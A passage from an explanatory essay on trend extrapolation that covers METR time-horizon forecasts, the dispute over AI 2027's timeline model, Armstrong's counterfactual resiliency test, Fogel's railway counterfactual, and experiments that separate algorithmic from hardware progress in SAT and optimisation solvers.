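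| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

All three rows assume exponential growth and include the models from 2024 onwards. They differ only in how many older models they include. Even so, the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest after one year, and 23 times the lowest after two (about 1,600 hours compared with 70).

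We can't use goodness of fit to decide which row to use. The long period averages out unusually good and bad models, but it includes systems that developers trained in quite different ways. The short period reflects current methods, but it contains fewer models and may coincide with a temporary burst of progress. Choosing the period after seeing the results in effect adds another free parameter.

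METR's tasks also limit how well anyone can check these forecasts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even the slowest trend in the table passes 16 hours in 311 days, so METR would need longer tasks to tell which of the three forecasts was best.

Later measurements count against the slowest trend. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out about four months earlier, and on the two faster trends the increase from its horizon to 16 hours would have taken 207 and 140 days. This comparison does not show that even the fastest trend is too slow, because it covers just two models and the newer result is at the edge of what METR can measure. The UK AI Security Institute, in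 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon, which is close to the middle row. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the differences between the rows.

### The timelines model of AI 2027

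In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A technical supplement used a model to forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the supplement and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objecting mainly to the model's structure.

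The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, set that threshold at a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. In the version of the curve that caused most of the argument, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As titotal showed, this description implies the equation

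$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T_0$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ is the reduction, here 0.1. The exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens after $T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months.

The forecasters called this curve "superexponential", but titotal pointed out that the word covers every curve that grows faster than an exponential. The supplement gave this particular curve a probability of 40 to 45%, without estimating the 10% from data or allowing for uncertainty about it. Even the curve it called exponential grew faster than exponentially once the model added AI's future contribution to AI research.

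To show how weakly the data constrained the curve's shape, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the forecasters' curve with its parameters adjusted to fit, and the other made the logarithm of the horizon a quadratic function of time. They fitted almost equally well, but the first reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the second had reached a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters' full model had at least six parameters, and later versions had more.

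titotal then drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each one with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the two thresholds.

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
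| The fast trend of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), said in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that they liked this part of the essay. They agreed that many curves fit the past, but defended a faster-than-exponential curve with two arguments that don't depend on the fit. The first is that METR measures horizons by comparison with humans, so an AI that outperforms humans on coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential curve can reach with finite computing power and research. The second is that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years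 to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

The first argument has a weakness that the forecasters partly acknowledged. Even a very capable AI may fail more often as tasks get longer, and its horizon would then be enormous but finite. titotal doubted the second argument because practice material is much easier to find for short tasks than for long ones. titotal also found the end of the curve hard to believe, because even with no help from AI research, the horizon would at one stage go from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks, while computing power and training data hardly changed. Neither argument determines when the acceleration starts or gives a reason for a reduction of 10% rather than 3%. Lifland estimated how difficult successive doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve rose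 too aggressively at short horizons, but he found no better curve that was similarly simple. The forecasters kept the curve's form for their next model and changed the reduction to about 8%.

Another objection was that the date of infinity depends on $T_0$ and $\alpha$ but not on the starting horizon $H_0$, so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach it on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a good reply. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so on their rule the first doubling would take 16 years and infinity would be about 163 years away. However, the reply relies on doublings having become steadily easier in the past, and 11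 data points are too few to establish that.

The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the forecasters put the best human performance at a score of 1.5. They described fitting a logistic curve to AI scores with a ceiling of 2.0, which they had chosen. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was so low that AI had nearly reached it already. The forecasters answered that the ceiling couldn't be that low, because known solutions to the tasks scored higher. They were right to use that knowledge, though it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. They had also reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The fitted curve did not directly affect the simulation, which used dates that the forecasters had set by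 judgement.

The model, when run backwards, implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the mismatch to a bug. The code interpolated the total speed instead of the extra speed that AI provides. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. After the correction, the faster-than-exponential curve matched METR's past data much better and the exponential curve matched them worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not run this check before publication, and wrote that "we got lucky that it looks this good".

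The modelers hadn't tuned the model to pass the check, so the improved match is slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary fit. But they already knew METR's data when they built the model, so the match isn't a prediction.

Correcting all known mistakes moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug alone accounted for nine months of the delay. The forecasters paid titotal $500 but rejected most of the critique. They argued that people have to make decisions about the future of AI anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several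 places.

A model with parameters set by judgement can still be useful. A forecaster can use it to find that two of their beliefs conflict, as happened in the backward run. But it isn't independent evidence for the beliefs that went into it, and a casual reader could easily have mistaken the supplement's graphs for extrapolations from data. One graph that the group circulated widely did not come from the model, yet two of the forecast's authors had compared a new AI system with its curve and called the match weak evidence for the forecast.

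### What the later record can settle

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with events so far. Across its quantitative measures, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio continued, 23 months of predicted progress would take 35 months, and the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive about a year later.

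This counts against the scenario's dates but has less to do with titotal's objections. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so they had reason to expect events to fall behind it. A slow start is also compatible with a curve that later accelerates. The forecasters were grading themselves, with a cutoff at the end of 2025, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was hard to measure how much AI was speeding up research, one of the most important quantities in the model.

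The scenario's prediction that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025 was easier to check. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and calls this remarkably close. But the forecasters had made the prediction only in April, so a delay of a month or more was large relative to the forecast period. The test has since lost much of its value. An OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later rated the test "Flawed" in September 2026.

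The record bears more directly on whether the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a temporary burst, a possibility both titotal and METR had raised. A return to doubling every seven months now looks unlikely, since later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Progress could still level off at 10 hours, because titotal's curves describe the 80% horizon, which by titotal's rough ratio is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours would then correspond to an 80% horizon of about four hours, below the 10-hour level.

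The shape of the curve is still disputed. The table compares the forecasters' original curve, without the extra help from AI research, with ordinary exponential growth that doubles every four months. Both start at 15 minutes in early 2025.

| Months from the start | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 2 hours |
| 18 | 7.2 hours | 5.7 hours |
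| 24 | 38 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 128 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 610 hours |

After a year the curves are almost identical, so even a perfect record of that year would not have shown which was right. By October 2026, about 18 months from the start, they differ by roughly a quarter, which is about as large as METR's correction in March. They separate clearly during 2027, but by then both are well beyond the range that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

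## Changing the past to test a trend

When several curves fit the same record, waiting for enough data to tell which is right can take years. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a quicker check for models that extend a past trend without a causal explanation. The check is to imagine that history had gone differently and ask whether the model's forecast would still have been right.

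### Armstrong's test

A model $M$ uses past trends $T$ to make a prediction $P$, and $O$ is the actual outcome. Armstrong looked for plausible changes to history that would make $P$ differ from $O$. A change might alter $T$, and therefore $P$, but not $O$, or it might alter $O$ but not $T$ or $P$. If either kind of change is easy to find, the model would have failed in a history that could easily have happened, so its success in ours may be luck.

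Armstrong practised on a deliberately silly model in which the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517, no matter what happened outside Europe. To alter the outcome, he imagined huge asteroids landing in the English Channel. Luther still publishes his theses and the model still predicts Western dominance, but it doesn't happen. To alter the input, he moved a Luther-like critic to 1217, assuming that the Church had begun selling indulgences (pardons from punishment for sin) much earlier. The Church ignores or burns this critic, and European history continues much as before, but the model now predicts Western dominance in 1617, three centuries too early.

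A defender of the model could reply that everyone takes the absence of asteroid strikes for granted, or that Luther's theses mattered only because Europe in 1517 had printing presses, educated readers and rulers willing to defy the Church. Armstrong welcomed such replies because they force people to state their assumptions and argue about causes.

### The three trends

Armstrong applied the test to three forecasts, starting with Hanson's theory of growth eras. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he preferred, output grows exponentially within each era, and the old and new economies combine as

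$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are their sizes and $a$ determines how abruptly one replaces the other. If $a$ is 1 they simply add up, a large $a$ gives a sudden switch, and an $a$ near zero gives a very gradual one. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
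| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The 2020 date looks odd because the model places the present in the middle of a slow transition, during which output doubled about every 15 years. Output grew about 250 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and about 140 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If the next era brings a similar jump, output will double every one to two and a half weeks.

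The model is much less informative about when the next era will begin. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The preferred version then forecast 22-fold growth over the next century, and a simpler version that adds four exponential curves forecast 35-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. This tests the model's forecasts of growth within an era, but not its forecast of another jump, because no new era began during that century. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

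Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traced acceleration back to the origin of life. He argued that evolution and technology both use the results of one stage to produce the next, so each stage takes less time. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, major steps in the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and major technological changes now take a few years. He also plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his account, it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to continue the acceleration, as electronics had done when mechanical calculators reached their limits. His theory explains the acceleration by this feedback loop between stages, but his forecast relies mainly on extending the curve.

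The third forecast was Moore's law itself.

### Two failures and a pass

Armstrong found it easy to change the dates and growth rates in Hanson's model. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer. More nutritious crops and hundreds of animals suitable for domestication, instead of 30 or 40, could have brought farming sooner. An ancient Greek city might have industrialised. Computing would have come later without the Second World War and Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, and earlier if Charles Babbage had completed the mechanical computers he designed for the British government in the nineteenth century. Armstrong argued that in each of these worlds, Hanson would have forecast brain emulations (the uploads of Yudkowsky's thought experiment) for a completely different time.

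He could also change when emulations arrive while keeping the economic record the same. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning. If decision-making depended on a small and separate part of the brain, emulations might have worked in the 1960s or 1970s. A more delicate brain could have delayed them indefinitely. Hanson's model would have made the same forecast in all these worlds because it doesn't include brain anatomy.

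Kurzweil's model failed in similar ways. Its timeline includes all of evolution, so asteroids, climate and drifting continents could have changed the pace, and an early disaster could have killed all humans.

Armstrong struggled to find a change to the past that would have broken Moore's law. He considered scarce silicon, an early bankruptcy of Intel, the absence of photolithography (printing circuits with light) and a missing use for computers. None would clearly have stopped the trend, which had already continued through major changes in technology and in what people used computers for. He concluded that Moore's law was resilient, though he called the method informal and subjective.

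### Objections

Several commenters doubted his judgement of what was plausible. One wrote that "our imaginations aren't magic" and that an argument based on the author's sense of plausibility has no other support. Another pointed out that if steam engines, philosophers and mathematicians had been enough, Greece would have industrialised. Useful steam engines also needed cheap coal, iron that could hold pressure, and parts that fitted closely. A third suggested taking any invention and asking why nobody had made it twenty years earlier. Usually it was impossible or too expensive. By this standard, if Babbage had succeeded, mechanical computing would have arrived decades earlier, but electronic computing would not, because it depended on later inventions.

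Armstrong answered that proposing a counterfactual doesn't end the argument. The model's defenders can show that the altered history is impossible, which moves the discussion to causes. The test is therefore a useful way to start an argument, but its result is only as reliable as the causal knowledge people bring to it.

Armstrong's case against Hanson is also weak because the test requires $T$ and $O$ to diverge, and an early industrial revolution would probably have moved both by bringing early computers too. Hanson's model also depends on the number of doublings in each era rather than its length in years. Industrialising 2,000 years earlier would have removed about 2.2 of farming's doublings. If the industrial era also lost 2.2 doublings, the next era would arrive 14 years sooner after industrialisation if the industrial doubling time were 6.3 years, or 33 years sooner if it were 15.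 One commenter had guessed a decade. Changing growth rates doesn't help Armstrong much more. If farming output had doubled twice as fast, the projected doubling times would still have been roughly one to five weeks. The examples about brain anatomy avoid this problem, but they require a different human body.

Another complaint was that Armstrong had been too lenient on Moore's law, since an asteroid in 1985 would have broken it as well. He replied that he applied the same rule to each model, altering only the kinds of events that its own timeline already contains. Kurzweil's timeline includes mass extinctions, so adding another is fair. The timeline of Moore's law includes recessions, which seem to have done it little harm. He accepted that politics might be different, because there was some evidence that communist countries' own computer industries had not followed Moore's law. The law may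 hold only in market economies.

One commenter thought the results simply reflected the number of observations, four for Hanson's eras and about 25 for Moore's law. Armstrong replied that the longer histories include Moore's law and so contain at least as much data. But as another reader noted, the relevant observations for Hanson's forecast are whole eras and the jumps between them. More years of computer prices don't add another jump, so the small sample is a serious problem for the forecast even if no imaginary history undermines it.

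Another objection concerned the repeated invention of farming. People hunted and gathered for about two million years, and then, according to one commenter, at least seven separate populations took up farming within a few thousand years. An unknown common cause might have made the timing hard to change, so a history in which one group farmed much earlier could be impossible. Armstrong agreed that this would strengthen Hanson's model. The commenters disagreed about whether the end of the last glacial period was the cause. If it was, local accidents mattered less than Armstrong supposed, but a different climate could still have changed the date everywhere.

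Moore's law also passed the test partly because nobody knew what caused the trend. Armstrong wrote that some trivial change might derail it, but nobody knew which. A later count of chip researchers provides some of the missing knowledge. Using the difficulty estimated from that count, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown by a factor of about 1,100 by 2014, instead of about three million, and the doubling time would have risen to nearly eight years. In Armstrong's terms, this changes $O$ without changing the data up to 1971. A defender could reply that Moore's law assumes growing research budgets, but would then be starting to specify its causes.

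Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced hand-picked accidents with random ones. His model of world output takes roughly the form

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \epsilon$$

where $y$ is output, $s$ and $\delta$ are constants, and $\epsilon$ is a random shock at each moment. He estimated $B$ at 0.55, so a doubling of the economy raises the first term by 46%. The actual past is one of many paths the equation could have produced. In another, an epidemic or a change in climate might delay the wheel by a thousand years.

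This makes the role of chance explicit, but the shocks never change the equation. Roodman's median path reaches infinite output in 2047, and the model gives a chance of only about $10^{-69}$ that this never happens. Since infinite output is physically impossible, that number assumes the model is true and doesn't measure how likely that is. Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. A participant in the discussion of *does economic history point toward a singularity* explained that a model needs a precise account of chance because, if it allows errors of any kind, every curve fits the data, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline.

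### America without railways

Historians had already tried to measure an imaginary past. In the 1960s, the economist Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. His measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of doing without a technology everything that people did with it:

$$\text{social saving} = (c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}})\,Q_{\text{new}}.$$

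Here $c$ is the cost per unit and $Q_{\text{new}}$ is the quantity people use after the innovation. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the example of a million people who pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, a saving of $2 million.

Fogel supposed that, without railways, goods would have travelled by river, canal and wagon. According to National Review, wagons were so expensive that farming would have been profitable only within about 40 miles of navigable water, but 76% of 1890 farmland lay within that distance. Fogel also included canals that Americans could have built. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, he concluded that railways had raised output per person by only a few percent by 1890. This contradicted the common belief that they had been indispensable to American growth.

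Critics disagreed about what Fogel had measured. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, argued that such figures bore no direct relationship to the railways' contribution to growth. One problem is that the social saving formula holds the quantity shipped fixed, although people would ship less if transport cost more. This overstates the benefit, so Fogel's small estimate should have been even smaller. Leunig shows how large the error can be. If every 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%, and the innovation halves the price, the benefit to consumers is 69% of the social saving. If the price falls to a tenth, the benefit is only 26%.

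Other effects push the estimate up. Economists who use the formula usually assume competitive markets in which prices equal costs, so a dollar saved on transport is worth a dollar to the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped that assumption in *Growth Off the Rails*. If factories use too little labour and material, an extra dollar of these inputs might produce $1.30 of goods. When cheaper transport lets the factories expand, the economy gains 30 cents on each extra dollar of inputs, as well as the saving on freight. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* reports their estimate that productivity in 1880 would have been 25% lower without railways, compared with about 3% using Fogel's method.

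Fogel's canals also look less effective in later work. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated each county's access to markets along the cheapest available routes. They estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut total farmland value by 64%, and that feasible new waterways would have recovered only 13% of that loss. Land values can fall much further than output, so the 64% doesn't directly contradict Fogel's estimate of a few percent. But the productivity estimates do conflict, differing by a factor of eight for the same country and year, largely because the economists made different assumptions about what else would have changed.

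### Rules for an imaginary history

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for judging counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. The principles that link the change to its result should be consistent with each other and with the changed event, which rules out removing a cause while keeping something that depended on it. The argument should change as little history as possible and agree with well-established theories and statistical regularities. Its linking principles should also have consequences that people can check against other evidence.

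Fogel's principles are clear, and others came to disagree with him by testing them against freight rates and land prices. Armstrong's scenario of hibernating humans requires rewriting a great deal of history, and his scenario of an industrial Greece may include engines without the metalworking needed to build them. Giving Babbage more money would change very little at first, but its effect on the twentieth century depends on a long chain of further assumptions.

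Lucas's argument about economic policy, which Yudkowsky used against extending Moore's law, suggests one more rule: a counterfactual should rely on relations that survive the change. Suppose unemployment follows

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^{e}$ is the inflation people expect, all in percent. While people expect 2%, the record shows unemployment of 5% when inflation is 2%, and of 4% when it is 4%. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 4% by accepting 4% inflation permanently. But once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%. The pattern in the record disappears, but the equation still holds, so it is the one to use in a counterfactual.

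Expectations affect computing too. One of Armstrong's commenters noted that the semiconductor industry used Moore's law as its road map, which might explain some of the law's accuracy. Another replied that planning can't explain everything, because otherwise the industry could have planned to double every month. If both are right, the trend reflects both what was technically possible and what companies expected from one another. If chips had been slower, those companies would have planned differently.

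### Chips that double every three years

If transistor counts had doubled every three years since 1971 instead of every two, a chip in 2014 would have had about 140 times fewer transistors than it did, or about as many as a real chip of 2000. The change in doubling time is modest, since Burg and Ausubel found that the density of Intel's chips doubled only every 33 months after 1973.

The change still needs a cause. Chips could have improved more slowly because there was less research or because each improvement was harder to find. The table shows both cases, calculated with the earlier equation for research effort and difficulty, with research effort in the real 1971 set to 1.

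| | Actual history | Less research | Harder improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Growth in transistors, 1971–2014 | 3 million-fold | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold |
| Research effort in 2014 | 18 | 4.6 | 18 |
| Extra research for each successive doubling | 14% | 14% | 22% |

In a scenario with less research, effort would have started a third lower in 1971 and grown by about 4.5% a year instead of 6.8%. Companies pay for research largely out of sales, so customers must have bought fewer chips, or investors and governments must have provided less money. It would be inconsistent to keep the actual growth of personal computers and mobile phones while removing the income they brought to chip-makers. The missing engineers would also have worked on something else. Leunig warns that one common method of measuring technology's contribution to growth treats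 such resources as if they would have stood idle.

Chip designers would have had weaker computers too. The 14% estimate already includes the effect of tools that improve along with the chips, so subtracting more for weaker tools would count that effect twice. The sealed-box experiment is different because it changes the engineers' computers separately from the chips they are designing. Customers would have made up for some of the missing speed by buying more machines, keeping them longer and writing less wasteful software, much as Fogel's farmers would have used canals. The way people buy computers and write software today is therefore a poor guide to how customers would have coped, because those habits developed while computers were improving quickly.

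If improvements had been harder to find, research effort could still have followed its actual path, but other facts would have to change. Companies would have made less progress for the same money, and many would have cut their budgets, slowing chip progress even further. A counterfactual that keeps the doubling time at three years therefore needs a reason for companies to keep spending, as well as an explanation of why improvements were harder to find. A change in the physics of silicon would probably have affected solar cells and camera sensors too, and it would change far more of history than a change in budgets would.

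The two histories contain identical chips but differ in what more research would achieve. In the history with less research, if effort in 2014 suddenly rose from 4.6 to the actual level of 18, the doubling time would initially fall from three years to about nine months. In the history with harder improvements, effort is already 18, and the doubling time is still three years.

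## Running new algorithms on old machines and old algorithms on new ones

Researchers can separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware by running a modern program on a twenty-year-old machine, or an old program on a modern one. Nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry with a smaller research budget, but running modern programs on old machines recreates part of a counterfactual hardware timeline, because it measures what today's algorithms could do if computers had stopped improving.

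### Twenty years of logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran the experiment on the logic problem of satisfiability (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT formula combines variables, each either true or false, using "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that none exist. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true if a and c are both true. This formula has only eight possible combinations of values, but one with 50 variables has about a quadrillion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as formulas grow.

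In the early 1990s, the leading systematic solvers guessed a value, worked out what followed, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and record a new rule against that combination, so they don't try it again elsewhere in the search. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, became dominant around 2000, and programmers have been refining it since.

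Fichte and colleagues formed two teams of three solvers each. The first team's modern solvers ran on a computer from 1999 with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor. The second team's solvers, which dated from 1996 to 2003, ran on a computer from 2019 with two Xeon processors at up to 3 gigahertz. Each solver attempted the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

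Fichte and colleagues had difficulty finding problems that suited both teams. A modern solver finished almost every problem in the oldest public set in under a second, while some recent competition problems were too large for the old computer. They chose a sample from competitions held in 2009 and 2012. They also had to install a current operating system and compiler on the old computer, so the test did not completely reconstruct the conditions of 1999.

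They ran every solver on both machines, and the table gives the number of problems each one solved.

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The modern solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the modern one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But modern solvers on the modern computer averaged 191, far more than either mixed pairing.

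### Dividing the gain

To see where the difference comes from, take zChaff as the old algorithm and CaDiCaL as the new one. Between them, the two kinds of progress raised the number of solved problems from 48 to 190, a gain of 142. The new algorithm alone, on the old computer, adds 50. The new computer alone, with the old algorithm, adds 23. The remaining 69 problems need both:

$$190 - 98 - 71 + 48 = 69.$$

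Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. Because of it, we can't say what share of the progress came from hardware. If the new computer comes first, it adds 23 problems and the new algorithm then adds 119. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 50 and the computer then adds 92. Hardware accounts for 16% of the gain in the first case and 65% in the second, even though the measurements are the same.

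A simple model illustrates why better algorithms may get more out of better hardware. Suppose the time needed to solve a problem of size $n$ grows as $b^n$. In a fixed time, a computer that is $k$ times as fast can solve problems that are larger by

$$\Delta n = \frac{\ln k}{\ln b}.$$

If $b$ is 2, a computer 20 times faster increases the manageable size by about 4. If a better algorithm lowers $b$ to 1.1, the same speedup increases it by about 31. Real solvers are much less regular, and their running time depends on a problem's structure as well as its size.

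The figure of 69 turned out to be unreliable. In a February 2021 revision, Fichte and colleagues checked the solvers' answers and found that zChaff had given nine wrong ones. Grasp had a bug in the code that reads the input, which made its behaviour unpredictable. The researchers replaced both with other solvers from 2003, including Forklift, and ran the new computer at a lower, more reproducible speed. The table shows the same calculation for several pairs. "Best of three" counts a problem as solved if any of a team's three solvers solved it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote both programs in the last row.

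| Old and new algorithm | Algorithm alone | Hardware alone | Only together | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zChaff and CaDiCaL, 2020 version | 50 | 23 | 69 | 142 |
| zChaff and CaDiCaL, revised | 60 | 22 | 62 | 144 |
| Forklift and CaDiCaL, revised | 57 | 62 | 22 | 141 |
| Best of three, revised | 71 | 81 | −7 | 145 |
| Knuth's backtracking and clause-learning solvers, revised | 24 | 0 | 68 | 92 |

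With Forklift as the old algorithm, the interaction shrinks to 22. For the best of three it is slightly negative, partly because the set contains only 200 problems. The best old solvers solved 53 on the old computer, and adding the two separate gains of 71 and 81 would give 205, which is more than the set contains. The test was too easy to show the full combined advantage of modern solvers on a modern computer.

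Knuth's two solvers make a useful comparison because he wrote both in the same style and without tricks for particular hardware. With twenty years of hardware improvements, his clause-learning solver went from solving 30 problems to 98, while his backtracking solver solved only six on either machine. Most of the problems were too hard for the backtracking solver, though, so even a substantial gain in speed would not have shown up in its count. Together, the comparisons support a strong interaction between algorithms and hardware for some old solvers, but they don't give a single estimate of its size for the whole field.

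A more common design runs old and new algorithms on the same computer. Biere (2023) described a "SAT Museum" that runs 25 competition winners from 1992 to 2023 on one machine, using problems from seven competitions. He was replying to researchers who had claimed that progress in SAT solving had stalled, and he reported that solvers were still getting faster. This is good evidence of algorithmic progress on modern hardware, but without tests on an old machine, we can't tell how much of that progress would also occur there.

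### The difficulty of the task

A linear programming solver finds the best plan when costs and limits are proportional to quantities, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. Integer programming adds the requirement that some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimated that hardware made these solvers about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them another 9 times faster for linear problems and about 50 times faster for integer ones, for total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

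The estimate of the hardware gain comes from running old programs on a Pentium III and a modern processor, and the estimate of the algorithmic gain comes from comparing old and new programs on the modern processor. Multiplying the two gives the total gain when the computer improves first and the programs second. In that order, any gain that needs both improvements counts as algorithmic progress, as 119 of the 142 extra logic problems did when counted the same way. Measuring the opposite order would require running modern solvers on the old machine, but the newest ones don't run on it.

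Speed-ups for individual problems also varied enormously around these averages. One problem took 54 seconds with the old solver on the old machine and 1.6 seconds with the new solver on the new machine, a 33-fold speed-up. Another went from about 32 hours to under three seconds, a speed-up of more than 43,000-fold. Koch and colleagues found 149 problems that no old solver could finish within 24 hours even on the modern computer, so no finite speed-up can be calculated for them. They pointed out that an experimenter could obtain any average by including more such problems and allowing more time.

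Earlier work on integer programming showed the same pattern. According to Koch and colleagues, Robert Bixby and others compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of one solver and found an average speed-up of about 12 across 758 problems. For problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours, the average was 528. The two averages differ only because they cover different sets of problems.

Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for an integer problem. A new algorithm first makes it solvable, then algorithms and hardware both reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, almost all further gains come from hardware. They also describe a linear problem with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when its creators published it in January 2008. A solver finished it in April 2009 after 139 days, and a later solver took 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and two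 terabytes of memory. They call this infinite progress in the first year and 200-fold progress in the following decade.

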